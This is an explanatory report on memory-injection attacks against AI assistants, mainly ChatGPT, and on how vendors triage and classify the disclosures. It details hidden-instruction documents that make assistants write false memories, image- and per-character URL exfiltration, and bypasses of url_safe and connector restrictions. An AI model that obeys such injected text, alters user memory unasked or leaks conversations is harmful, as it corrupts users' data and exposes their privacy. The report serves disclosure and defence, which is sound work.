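# How AI vendors classify reports of memory injection: safety issue or security vulnerability

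## What a memory injection report says, and how vendors sort reports

Memory injection is an attack on AI assistants that keep notes about their users. An attacker hides instructions in a document, an image or a web page. When a user asks the assistant to read it, the assistant adds, changes or deletes a note without the user asking it to, and this affects later conversations. Security researchers have reported such attacks to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other vendors since 2024, and the vendors disagree about how to classify them. Some have handled a report as a security vulnerability, others as misuse of a product feature or as a fault in the model's behaviour. The classification determines which team works on the report and whether the researcher gets paid, and it can also affect whether users are told about the problem.

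### How assistant memory works

A language model retains nothing between conversations. For an assistant to remember that its user lives in Leeds, the vendor has to store that fact as text outside the model and insert it into the model's context (all the input the model receives when it generates a reply) in a later conversation. These stored notes are the assistant's memory. Adding, changing or deleting a note counts as a memory write.

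OpenAI launched memory in ChatGPT in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, its 2026 account of the feature. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described the original mechanism in *ChatGPT*, a 2024 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He had got ChatGPT to print its system prompt, the text that a vendor places ahead of every conversation. The prompt included a tool named "bio". When a user typed something like "please remember that I like cookies", the model called the tool, which saved a note, and "Memory updated" appeared above the reply. The system prompt ended with a list of all the saved notes, so every new chat began with them in context. Tenable, a security company, describes the same arrangement and adds that the feature is on by default and that ChatGPT also saves details it rates as important.

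Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the general scheme into two lines:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

Here M is the store of notes, and U is what the user submits, made up of a question q and any attached material d. W is whatever writes to the store, and M′ is the store afterwards. The first line covers only additions, though real memory tools can also delete notes. In a later conversation, the user submits U′, R picks out notes from the store, and G produces the reply y. The weak point is U, because W takes in d along with q, and a stranger may have written d.

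Products differ in how they build W and R. In some, the model itself calls a memory tool, as in ChatGPT in 2024. In others, a separate program called a memory manager selects what to save from the conversation. Retrieval can load every note or only those that resemble the user's question. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT that draws notes out of past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt memory around that process. By October 2026 OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* listed files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and described the old itemised list as the "legacy" option. Users of the newer version get a summary, which can leave details out, so a planted note is harder to spot than it was in 2024, when users could read the full list.

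### From a shared document to a false memory

Indirect prompt injection occurs when an assistant reads content for its user and follows instructions hidden in it. It works because the user's request and the third party's document reach the model as text in the same context, and the model cannot reliably tell which has authority. Memory injection is an indirect prompt injection that makes the assistant write to its memory when the user did not ask it to.

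In an invented example, a colleague forwards a shared document with plans for a team dinner. Someone outside the company has added a passage addressed to AI assistants, in white type on a white page.

1. The user asks the assistant to summarise the document, and the assistant reads all of it, white type included.
2. The model follows the hidden passage as if the user had typed it.
3. The assistant saves a note: the user is a vegetarian.
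4. A month later the user asks for somewhere to eat near the office and gets a list of vegetarian restaurants. Nothing in the new conversation points back to the document.

Deleting the original chat may not remove an injected memory, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chat history.

Rehberger carried out all four steps against ChatGPT in 2024. When he referred to a Google document in a chat, ChatGPT saved a series of notes to memory, one for each bullet point, and recalled them in a new conversation. An uploaded image could also make ChatGPT save notes, as could a web page, though less reliably. He also found that an injected instruction could erase all stored notes.

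Two years later Pulipaka and colleagues measured writing, retrieval and use separately, across six models. They got false notes written at high rates on most of the models and at a much lower rate on one. Rates were lower when a separate memory manager did the writing than when the model itself called the tool. They also tested a small sample of attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and almost all worked. Those attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result cannot give a success rate for attacks in general. Stored false notes were retrieved mostly when the user's question was close to their subject. The vegetarian note, for example, would be retrieved for a question about restaurants but seldom for one about a spreadsheet.

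One of their results bears directly on whether to label these reports safety issues or security vulnerabilities. The attack succeeded or failed against the same model depending on how the surrounding software presented the document, how it described the memory tool, and where it marked text as untrusted. If a vendor can make the attack succeed less often by changing those things, a fault in the model is at most part of the cause.

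### A false note and a leak

The dinner document lets a stranger change what the assistant has on file about the user, but nobody outside the account learns anything. This breaks *integrity*, the security property that nobody alters data without authority. A planted memory can also break *confidentiality*, the property that nobody discloses data without authority. In a June post on guarding AI memory, Microsoft (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a shared document leads the assistant, some days later and in an unrelated conversation, to save an instruction from the attacker. The attacker then receives every update to the user's schedule.

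For that to happen, the assistant needs a way to send data out, known as an exfiltration channel. Loading an image from the web is a common one. The user's software requests the image from a server, and whoever runs that server can read the address requested. If the assistant puts the user's words in the address, loading the image sends them to the server. Without such a channel, a planted memory can still mislead the user, but it can't be used to send the user's data to the attacker.

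Vendors tend to treat the two outcomes differently, for practical reasons. A researcher can prove a leak by showing the stolen text in a server log, and an engineer can often stop it with ordinary code, such as by refusing to load images from unknown addresses. The harm from a false note is harder to measure. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini assistant, rates disinformation planted in long-term memory as a minor safety matter with negligible privacy, financial and operational impact. That rating looks too low, because the study's own example is an instruction to keep recommending investment in a crowdfunding project, which causes financial harm if it works. By February, Microsoft (2026) had found a growing number of real memory attacks aimed at promotion, some of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, so some people evidently see value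 in biasing an assistant's memory. The harm also depends on the note. Falsely recording that a user is vegetarian does little damage, but using the same attack to delete a true note about a nut allergy could be dangerous.

### What happens to a report

A researcher who gets the dinner document to work may find that the vendor has no channel for reporting it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public reporting channel. About 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for reports that meet published rules. About 16% had a formal programme that accepted reports without paying. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI problems.

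Where a vendor has a reporting channel, the researcher first has to choose the right form. In July 2024 OpenAI ran its bug bounty through Bugcrowd, a company that hosts such programmes, and told researchers to send "model safety issues" to a separate feedback form that carried no reward. Researchers therefore had to classify a finding before anyone at OpenAI had looked at it.

After receiving a report, the vendor first triages it, deciding whether it is valid, which team owns it and how serious it is. Google's staff start by classifying each report as a security vulnerability, a significant abuse risk or a non-issue, according to Google's *What is an abuse risk?*. Since March 2026, OpenAI has had two bounty programs, one for security and one for safety and abuse, and its teams may move a report from one to the other (OpenAI, 2026).

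The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) gives the usual definition of a security vulnerability, which is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (having data and services there when needed). OpenAI uses "model safety issue" for a fault in model behaviour, such as a jailbreak (a user persuading the model to break its own rules) or an invented answer. OpenAI said in 2024 that it kept these out of its bounty because they are not discrete bugs that an engineer can fix directly. Google uses "abuse risk" for harm that comes from misusing a product feature, as opposed to a loophole that Google must close.

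The false vegetarian example fits all of these fairly well. A stranger altered stored data, the model followed text it should have ignored, and the memory feature worked as designed but for the wrong person. OpenAI closed Rehberger's 2024 report as a "Model Safety Issue", but another triager could have classified the same facts as a security vulnerability.

Wording probably matters here too. When the policies that Piao and colleagues studied described AI flaws by the security goal at stake, such as access to another customer's data, they put them in scope in 91% of mentions. Ten policies put prompt injection in scope and four excluded it, while three put jailbreaking in scope and eight excluded it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that researchers do better to open with any leak than with the technique that caused it. When vendors excluded a type of AI flaw, the most common reasons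 were that it had no demonstrable impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Several also rejected problems that they could not reproduce consistently. A report about a single false note could be rejected for any of these reasons.

A report that passes triage gets a severity rating, which largely sets the payment. OpenAI's 2024 rules started from Bugcrowd's standard scale and let OpenAI adjust the rating for likelihood and impact at its sole discretion, with an explanation to the researcher if it lowered the rating. Findings rated "informational", the lowest level, earned nothing. Practice elsewhere varies. Of 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, Piao and colleagues found that 20 paid on the same scale as for ordinary bugs, nine paid more than for most ordinary bugs of similar severity, and four paid less. Whether a flaw is labelled a safety issue or a security vulnerability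 can matter less for payment than it once did. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that in October 2025 Google put its rewards for AI security flaws and AI abuse issues into a single table.

Deadlines also depend on how a report is classified. In its policy on public identifiers, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days. Its security team then validates the problem and works on a fix while the researcher keeps the vulnerability confidential. Under its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI aimed to let researchers publish within 90 days of receiving a report. Both targets apply to vulnerabilities, and OpenAI directs reports of safety issues elsewhere.

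Some reports end with a CVE, a public identifier for a recognised vulnerability, with a record that anyone can look up. The CVE Program authorises organisations to issue CVEs, and vendors often issue them for their own products, as OpenAI does. Under the programme's rules, an issuer must not decide for or against a CVE solely because the technology is AI. Flaws that involve prompt injection can also qualify. Prompt injection is entry 1427 in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and GCVE's *CWE-1427* page lists under it a flaw in the code-hosting software GitLab that let an attacker extract a private issue. The exact criteria for AI flaws are still under discussion. Minutes of the CVE Board record a draft playbook on when such flaws should get an identifier, from a working group that attributes most of the problems to the applications built on models and few to the models themselves.

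OpenAI's 2025 policy excludes model safety issues from CVEs. Under the same policy, OpenAI will generally not reserve a CVE for problems on its own servers, which hold ChatGPT's memory. So a memory report will usually leave no public CVE record, even if the security team accepts it, pays for it and fixes the problem. If a vulnerability is already public and the vendor declines to assign an identifier, the CVE Program's rules require a body higher up in the programme to make its own determination.

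When software that customers install has a flaw, they learn from a CVE that they need to update. Users of a hosted assistant have nothing to install, which is the usual argument for not issuing one. That argument doesn't fit memory well, because the note written by the dinner document stays in the store after the vendor blocks the route it used. Unless the vendor also looks for the note, only the user can remove it, and the user has no reason to suspect it is there.

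## OpenAI in 2024: a report closed, then a data leak repaired

Johann Rehberger sent OpenAI two reports about ChatGPT's memory in 2024. In May he reported that outside content could write to the memory, and OpenAI closed the ticket. In June he reported that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac app leak everything the user typed from then on, and OpenAI released a fix in September. The fix stopped the leak but did not address outside content writing to memory. Some press coverage wrongly treated the two reports as one flaw that OpenAI first dismissed and then took seriously.

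### May 2024: outside content writes to memory

Rehberger tried three routes to ChatGPT's memory tool: a file in a connected cloud drive, an uploaded image, and a web page that ChatGPT opened with its browsing tool. According to Fox News, the false memories he planted gave the user's age as 102 and home as the Matrix, and recorded a belief in a flat Earth.

The cloud drive route worked well, and he could plant dozens of notes at once. The image route also worked from start to finish. Embrace The Red has videos of both but no success rates, so it's hard to know how often an attacker would have succeeded.

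He had more trouble injecting memories through web pages, because ChatGPT fetched his page but then didn't call the memory tool. Attacks through browsing had been easy the year before, so he suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a defence, and he tried to work out what kind. He got past it by changing the injected instructions, which suggests that the defence was in the model, or in a second model checking the text. A control in ordinary code that switched the memory tool off as soon as outside content entered the conversation would have held regardless of the wording. Neither of his two methods was reliable yet. One had worked at least two or three times but not every time, and he called the other flaky.

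That unreliability didn't last. In a follow-up post, Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, he had web pages that added memories or erased them all, and he put their success rate close to 100%. (Adding was less dependable on an account that already had some memories, so he wrote another page for that case.)

ChatGPT did not ask the user to approve any of this. Users could see what had changed only afterwards, by clicking the "Memory updated" label. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) attributes the lack of an approval step to OpenAI's decision not to require human confirmation before ChatGPT saves a memory.

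OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not consider it a security vulnerability. Rehberger wrote that he would like to understand the reasoning. He objected that an attacker could change data stored in the user's profile, and through it every later conversation. He argued that this is a loss of integrity and "has nothing to do with 'model safety'". He seems to be right under the usual definition of a vulnerability.

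OpenAI's position has some merit. The unwanted write happened because the model obeyed text it should have ignored, and nobody had a complete fix for that. Rehberger points out in *Trust No AI* that developers have precise guidance for preventing SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile text runs as a database command, but nothing comparable for prompt injection.

Still, much of what he asked for in May did not depend on a better model. He wanted ChatGPT to stop calling tools automatically once outside content was in the conversation, to ask the user to confirm before deleting all memories, and to limit how many notes it saved at once. These are product decisions that a programmer can implement however the model responds to a hostile document.

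Rehberger kept publishing after OpenAI closed his report. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a web page plants a memory that makes ChatGPT refuse to answer, in that chat and in later ones, until the user finds and deletes it. Rehberger classifies this as an attack on availability because the user loses the service. So even without leaking data, memory writes could damage integrity and availability, two of the three properties in the standard definition of a vulnerability.

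### url_safe, and the apps that shipped without it

The leak Rehberger reported in June 2024 depended on an older flaw. In April 2023 he had told OpenAI that injected instructions could make ChatGPT display an image from an attacker's server, with the user's data in the image's address. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed it in May 2023 with a Content-Security-Policy, a setting that tells the browser which sites a page may load images from. OpenAI added its first defence, a check called url_safe, in December 2023, and only to the web version of ChatGPT.

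The check worked like this:

1. ChatGPT's reply arrives at the client (the web page or app on the user's device) and contains the address of an image.
2. The client sends that address to OpenAI's server.
3. The server returns a verdict, safe or not safe.
4. If the verdict is "not safe", the client doesn't load the image, and the attacker's server never receives the request.

Tenable found that the check ran on ordinary links in a chat as well as on images. OpenAI did not publish the criteria at the time, but Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* describes a rule that allowed an address only if it had already appeared in the conversation. That is a sensible test for leaks, because an address that ChatGPT has just assembled from the user's private data will normally be new.

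The fix was never complete. On the day he noticed it, Rehberger tried 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them loaded. An attacker could use such addresses to leak short pieces of text slowly, one character per request.

The bigger weakness was that the check depended on the client. OpenAI's server returned the result, but the client had to request it and act on it, and a client without that code loaded the image anyway. OpenAI therefore had to build the check into each app separately, as Rehberger pointed out immediately in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. The iPhone app of the time didn't have it. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI had put the check in the client so that replies could stream without delay, and suggested moving it to the server, where every app would benefit.

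OpenAI released a Mac app in 2024 without the check. According to Rehberger, the Android app also lacked it. This was an ordinary engineering lapse, since the company already had the defence and left it out of new products. It could be fixed without improving the model.

### June 2024: a planted memory that leaks later chats

Before ChatGPT had memory, an image leak was limited to one conversation, because the injected instructions were only in that chat's context. Once ChatGPT had memory, if the attacker's page could get it to save the leak instruction as a memory, the instruction would be in the context of every new chat.

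Rehberger built this attack and called it SpAIware. It worked if the user had ChatGPT open a malicious page or document just once. ChatGPT saved the attacker's instruction to memory and from then on added an image to its replies, with the user's messages and its own in the image's URL. When the Mac app loaded the image, the text appeared in the attacker's server log. In the final version, the image was invisible.

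He sent OpenAI the complete demonstration in June, according to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The injected text stopped working some time in July, and he found another method that worked. OpenAI may have been hardening the model against attacks like his, though the post doesn't establish that.

The web version of ChatGPT did not leak data this way, because it had url_safe. The same planted memory could therefore expose a user's conversations in the Mac app but not in a browser. Since ChatGPT's memories are tied to the account, not the device, a user could presumably have picked one up on the web and started leaking data only after opening the Mac app, perhaps weeks later.

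OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247, and Rehberger presented the attack at the BSides Vancouver Island security conference on 20 September. The fix came about three months after the June report and about seventeen months after he first reported the image leak.

The new version closed the exfiltration channel, The Hacker News reported, so the app could no longer send messages to an outside server by loading images. Rehberger said explicitly that OpenAI had fixed only this, and that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store arbitrary memories. He told users to review their memories regularly and delete suspicious ones, which updating the app would not do for them.

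Some news outlets correctly reported that the repair was incomplete. TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* called it a partial fix, and Futurism noted that the memory problem remained. OpenAI had extended memory to free, Team and Enterprise accounts at the start of September, according to The Hacker News. Far more people therefore had a memory that outsiders could write to when OpenAI closed the leak that same month.

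### Another leak report from the same month

A report by Gregory Schwartzman, a researcher at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, suggests that OpenAI's approach is not as simple as ignoring false memories and fixing leaks.

Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, showed that ChatGPT could leak a user's age or postal code through its browsing tool. ChatGPT had a rule against opening an address that it had altered to include personal data. Schwartzman got around this by listing addresses in the injected text and having ChatGPT choose among them based on the user's details, so that its choice revealed those details. The attack required the user to paste in a long text with the instructions buried in it.

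Memory made this worse. The attacker might want a detail that ChatGPT didn't yet know. In that case an initial injection could tell ChatGPT to save the detail whenever the user happened to mention it, and another, perhaps a month later, could collect it. (Schwartzman describes this two-stage version but his published demonstrations are of the collecting stage.)

Schwartzman reported the problem through Bugcrowd, which called it "non applicable". MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE Program, told him the work was very interesting but that it couldn't issue a CVE for a web application that customers don't control. Japan's IT promotion agency said it could do nothing either, roughly because OpenAI's terms made users responsible for what they put into ChatGPT and what came out. He then published his findings.

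So a demonstrated leak was not enough. Nobody has published OpenAI's reasons for treating the two cases differently, but they called for different repairs. Rehberger had found an app that lacked a check OpenAI already used elsewhere, so the repair was obvious. Schwartzman's attack stayed within ChatGPT's rule about which addresses it could open. Stopping it meant changing the rule or, as he proposed, temporarily blocking ChatGPT from opening addresses supplied by users, which would have removed a feature people used.

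### Did OpenAI change its mind?

PC Perspective's *OpenAI's Long Term Memory Can Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2024) gives the popular version of Rehberger's story, in which OpenAI said the flaw wasn't really a security concern and he then built a working attack that "made the company change their mind and start working on a fix".

OpenAI acted only after he had sent a more alarming demonstration, which showed a different harm. In May he had shown that outsiders could alter a user's memories, and in June he showed that they could read a user's conversations. OpenAI had treated leaks through images as a problem since at least December 2023, when it introduced url_safe, so it could add the missing defence to the Mac app without changing its position.

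Rehberger's September timeline still lists the May finding as a ticket closed as a model safety issue, and the behaviour he had reported still worked. OpenAI never said publicly that it had come to share his view that an unwanted memory write is a security vulnerability. People inside the company may have disagreed with the classification, and some of the hardening he encountered suggests that someone was working on the problem.

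OpenAI commented only in general terms, telling Fox News in November 2024 that "prompt injection in large language models is an area of ongoing research". The company said it addresses new techniques either in the model, through instruction hierarchy, or with defences in the application. Instruction hierarchy is OpenAI's research on training models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, so that a sentence in a web page doesn't carry the same weight as the user's request. The statement fits poorly with the May label, because OpenAI was counting application defences among its remedies for prompt injection after classing a prompt injection that altered stored data as a fault in the model's behaviour.

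According to the Fox article, Rehberger reported the leak in May and OpenAI took it seriously. But according to his own timeline, OpenAI closed the May ticket and he reported the leak in June. The timeline is the better source, since he sent the reports.

OpenAI still sorts reports in much the same way. It currently runs two bounty programmes, and the one for safety takes "prompt-injection and other AI safety issues", according to OpenAI's 2026 help page for the ChatGPT desktop app.

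### ChatGPT's defences since 2024

The product itself has changed a great deal, and the 2024 demonstrations are no guide to which attacks work today.

Leaking data through links and images has become harder. Rehberger reported further ways around url_safe in October 2024, and OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. He also reported in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* that the client no longer exposed url_safe. If that means the server now does the checking, OpenAI has removed the weakness that left the Mac app open to leaks.

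*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains OpenAI's current rule. ChatGPT loads a web address automatically only if that exact address is in an index of public addresses, built by a crawler with no access to anyone's conversations. Otherwise the system either tells the model to try another site or shows the user a warning first. An address containing someone's private data is unlikely to be in the index already.

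Some data can still get out. Rehberger pointed out that an attacker with enough indexed pages can leak text by assigning a page to each letter. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports getting an invented person's birthday out of ChatGPT through a web request in February 2026. OpenAI says the check doesn't protect against harmful instructions in a page's content, so it can't be expected to stop a page from planting a memory.

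OpenAI has also restricted memory. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that OpenAI left memory off when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version that carries out tasks on the web, in July 2025. VentureBeat attributed this to data leaks that OpenAI's own testers had demonstrated. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, by late 2025 ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after using a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail or Google Drive), and it could not open an attacker's web address stored in a memory.

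The connector rule closely resembles Rehberger's May 2024 recommendation to keep ChatGPT from calling its tools once outside content is in the conversation. It also shows that OpenAI could restrict memory writes in the application without waiting for a model that resists all injected text. However, Radware found that a file the user shared directly could still cause ChatGPT to write to memory. In December 2025, OpenAI fixed the vulnerability Radware had reported.

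Watching for "Memory updated" was reasonable advice in 2024, when ChatGPT wrote notes only during a conversation. In the version that OpenAI began releasing in June 2026, a background process creates the memories, so users can't count on catching a bad one as it forms.

OpenAI says a "Sources" panel may appear under a reply and list a past chat, file or email that contributed to it, though the panel may not show everything that shaped the answer. Someone who gets an odd restaurant recommendation may now be able to trace it to the document it came from. Users can also open a file they don't trust in a temporary chat, which does not create or update memories.

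None of this shows whether outside content can still write to ChatGPT's memory, though the small 2026 test by Pulipaka and colleagues suggests that it can.

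## OpenAI from late 2024 to 2026: reports from Tenable and Radware

The security companies Tenable and Radware sent OpenAI the next reports about ChatGPT's memory and the ways data could leak out of it. Tenable sent two in December 2024 and another in April 2025, and Radware sent two later in 2025. OpenAI responded to most of the leaks, usually within about three months. It has not announced a fix that would stop a web page or file from writing to memory, and Tenable's main report on that problem has no recorded decision.

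### Two reports in December 2024

By the end of 2024, ChatGPT had a barrier between web pages and memory. When a user asked it to open a page, a second model called SearchGPT read the page and passed back an answer. SearchGPT couldn't see the user's memories, so an attacker who took control of it through a hostile page should have gained little.

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, advisory TRA-2025-11, describes how a web page could indirectly make ChatGPT write to memory. Text on the page made SearchGPT include instructions for ChatGPT in its answer, which ChatGPT then followed. Attackers didn't need their own website, because they could post the text in a comment on someone else's article.

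The label "model safety issue", which OpenAI gave Rehberger's May report, fits this case less well. A model still followed text it should have ignored, but an attacker could also get instructions across a separation between two parts of the product. Security teams normally count that as a vulnerability. Tenable rated it medium severity.

OpenAI did not classify Tenable's report as a safety issue or a security vulnerability, at least on the record. Tenable asked for a security contact on 23 December and received an automatic reply directing it to Bugcrowd. On 30 December, OpenAI directed it there again. Tenable answered that it could not use Bugcrowd, for reasons not given in its log, and OpenAI replied that joining the bounty programme "is the only way for us to assist you". Later that day, an OpenAI employee wrote that Tenable had the right address, and Tenable sent the full report.

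On 3 January 2025, OpenAI added another person to the conversation. Tenable then asked for an update six times, the last on 16 March, and logged no replies. It published the advisory with the flaw still unfixed.

The other December report concerned url_safe, the check that decides which web addresses ChatGPT may load. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, advisory TRA-2025-06, reports that the check always accepted addresses on bing.com. Bing's search results are bing.com addresses that forward the visitor to another site, so anyone whose page appeared in Bing had a link that url_safe would accept. OpenAI received the report by email on 10 December and acknowledged it that day. Tenable then asked for an update six times, again with no logged answer except the addition of a new person on 3 January, and published without a fix.

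Together, the two reports described a complete attack in which an attacker could plant a memory and then use it to send data out. OpenAI had both reports before the end of the year.

### The April 2025 report

Tenable's next report got a much faster response. A link to ChatGPT could carry a prompt in its web address, and when a user clicked the link, ChatGPT submitted the prompt as soon as the page loaded. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), advisory TRA-2025-22, includes an example link that makes ChatGPT save an instruction to memory.

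Tenable reported this on 15 April and tried again on 21 April. The next day OpenAI had a fix running for 1% of users, and on 30 April it told Tenable that all users had the fix.

On 6 May Tenable found that the problem persisted despite the fix, and two days later OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas. OpenAI gave its final answer on 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish. It had improved url_safe and started using a signal that browsers send to show whether a request came from another site, so that ChatGPT could avoid automatically submitting a stranger's prompt.

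That repair restricted the exfiltration channel and closed one route by which an outsider could reach the memory tool. It put no new limit on the tool, so a document or web page could presumably still trigger it.

The process took 87 days from first report to final answer. Radware's two reports took 77 and 81 days, and the 2024 Mac app leak took about three months. Tenable's December logs end 84 and 76 days after it sent the full reports, so the lack of a fix by then was not unusual for OpenAI, although the silence was.

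The submission route explains little about why the April report went better. Tenable emailed the url_safe report without any trouble but met the same silence as with the memory report. It doesn't record how it sent the April report.

The type of flaw explains somewhat more. ChatGPT's own web page was submitting text that the user had not typed, and a web engineer could fix that without changing the model. But the Bing problem was also an ordinary flaw, in a list of trusted sites. If OpenAI simply fixed whatever it could with conventional code, it should have fixed that flaw quickly too. Severity may also have mattered, since Tenable rated the April flaw high and the December ones medium.

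Pressure from Tenable is another possible explanation. Tenable warned OpenAI twice that it was about to publish the April finding, and OpenAI sent its final answer the day after the second warning. The December logs contain no such warnings.

OpenAI added someone to both December conversations on the same day, and Tenable mostly followed up on both on the same dates. They may therefore have been a single stalled conversation rather than two separate decisions, which leaves very little to compare. The logs are about as consistent with OpenAI losing track of some email over the holidays as with OpenAI having decided that memory injection wasn't a security problem.

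### Which of Tenable's seven findings did OpenAI fix?

In November 2025 Tenable published all three flaws and four related ones. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, the company had worked with OpenAI to fix "some of the vulnerabilities", but several still worked in ChatGPT 5, released that August. TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* points out that Tenable did not list which flaws had been fixed and which still worked. ThreatCluster's *Multiple ChatGPT Security Bugs Allow Rampant Data Theft* adds that Tenable had trouble reproducing some of the flaws, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI had changed anything.

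Tenable's demonstrations help here, because it marked each one with the version of ChatGPT it had used.

| Finding | Reported working on ChatGPT 5 | Repair on record |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in comments on ordinary websites | Yes | None |
| Instructions on a page that ChatGPT finds by searching | Yes | None |
| A prompt in a link, submitted on one click | Yes, according to ThreatCluster | April 2025, revised by July |
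| url_safe bypass through Bing | Yes | Changes to url_safe by July 2025 |
| SearchGPT passing instructions to ChatGPT within a conversation | Yes | None |
| Text hidden from the user in a code block | Yes | None |
| Memory injection | No, shown only on ChatGPT 4o | None |

On the Bing entry, OpenAI said in July that it had improved url_safe, but Tenable still got private data past the check in a ChatGPT 5 demonstration. The bypass therefore lasted at least until August, about eight months after the report. Rehberger says url_safe was strengthened further around that month, so OpenAI may have closed the gap soon afterwards. Either way, every change relevant to this report was to the exfiltration channel.

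Of the seven flaws, only memory injection has no reported success on ChatGPT 5. OpenAI may have made the attack harder, or Tenable, which did most of its research on ChatGPT 4o, may not have tried it again on the new model. Users could still choose the older version when Tenable published, so an improvement limited to ChatGPT 5 would not have protected everyone. There is no good evidence that memory injection was among the flaws OpenAI fixed.

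### LayerX and the Atlas browser

In October 2025, shortly before Tenable published its report, the browser security company LayerX announced another way to write to ChatGPT's memory. A malicious page used the login stored in the user's browser to send ChatGPT a forged request. This technique, cross-site request forgery, is much older than language models. LayerX presented the problem as a flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's new browser, although it affected ChatGPT users in any browser. If LayerX's description is correct, the attack began with a request that OpenAI's servers should have refused, so it is hard to call it a fault in model behaviour. LayerX withheld the technical details, so outsiders could not verify its description.

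LayerX said it had told OpenAI, but no specific reply is public. eWeek's *ChatGPT Atlas Vulnerability Turns AI Browser Into Weapon* cited OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as acknowledging that prompt injection was an unsolved problem. OpenAI had referred Fortune (2025) to Stuckey's general comments on Atlas before LayerX published, so they were not a reply to its report. LayerX had reported a forged web request, which is a different problem with well-known defences. No fix is on record for either the memory write or what an attacker could do with it.

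### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Radware's first report described ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, ChatGPT's agent for long research tasks. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent collect personal data from a user's inbox and send it to an attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers, not the user's device, so a company whose employee used ChatGPT would see nothing unusual on its own network. ShadowLeak did not involve memory, but the report led to Radware's second.

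According to Radware (2025), OpenAI received the report on 18 June 2025, acknowledged the problem and gave notice of a fix on 3 September. OpenAI told The Record that it welcomed adversarial research because "it helps us improve". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) used what looks like Radware's email as its example of a modern attack, and noted that the attack had worked half the time in testing. OpenAI was evidently willing to fix a prompt injection problem when the report showed data leaving.

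The repair addressed the exfiltration channel. ChatGPT would now open a web address only exactly as it had received it, so it could no longer add a name or a home address to the end of an attacker's link.

Radware reported another attack, ZombieAgent, 23 days later, on 26 September. The attack gave ChatGPT a prepared web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order, without altering them. Schwartzman had used much the same idea in the 2024 report that Bugcrowd called "non applicable". This time Bugcrowd asked for more detail within two hours, reproduced the attack by 30 September and forwarded the report to OpenAI.

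The two demonstrations differed in ways that could justify different treatment. In Schwartzman's, the victim had to paste in a long text, and the examples leaked an age or a postal code. In Radware's, the victim only had to ask ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, and the attacker could take information from the inbox. Still, Bugcrowd's 2024 reply gave researchers little reason to expect that choosing among fixed addresses could count as a vulnerability.

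Bugcrowd handled the report quickly, but OpenAI was slower. On 28 October, after Radware sent an inquiry to support, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. Radware records a fix on 16 December.

ZombieAgent also involved memory, and it bypassed OpenAI's two existing restrictions, one on combining memory with connectors and the other on opening web addresses stored in a memory. Radware found that the connector restriction worked in only one direction, so ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector.

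Radware planted a memory through a file that the user shared. The memory contained no web address, only an instruction for ChatGPT to look up a particular email from the attacker before answering anything. That email contained the addresses. Neither restriction applied, and ChatGPT leaked data in every later conversation. A second planted memory made ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

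In a separate demonstration, Radware altered the medical history in a user's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. As in the nut allergy case, no data leaves the account, but someone could still get hurt.

### What the link rule blocks

OpenAI has not said publicly what it changed on 16 December. Six weeks later it described its current rule, which relies on its crawler's index of public web addresses. The ShadowLeak fix had depended on whether ChatGPT altered an address. Under the newer rule, an unaltered address can also fail if the crawler has not indexed it.

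OpenAI said it did not rely only on a list of trusted sites because a trusted site can redirect visitors elsewhere. Tenable had reported this weakness, with Bing as the trusted site, but OpenAI did not mention Tenable.

The rule blocks a freshly made address containing private data, and it blocks Radware's ready-made addresses as long as the crawler hasn't indexed them. An attacker could try to get them indexed, but would need 36 addresses for each character of the text, because Radware used a separate address for each letter and digit at each position to keep the characters in order. A twenty-character email address (ignoring punctuation) would take 720 pages in OpenAI's index.

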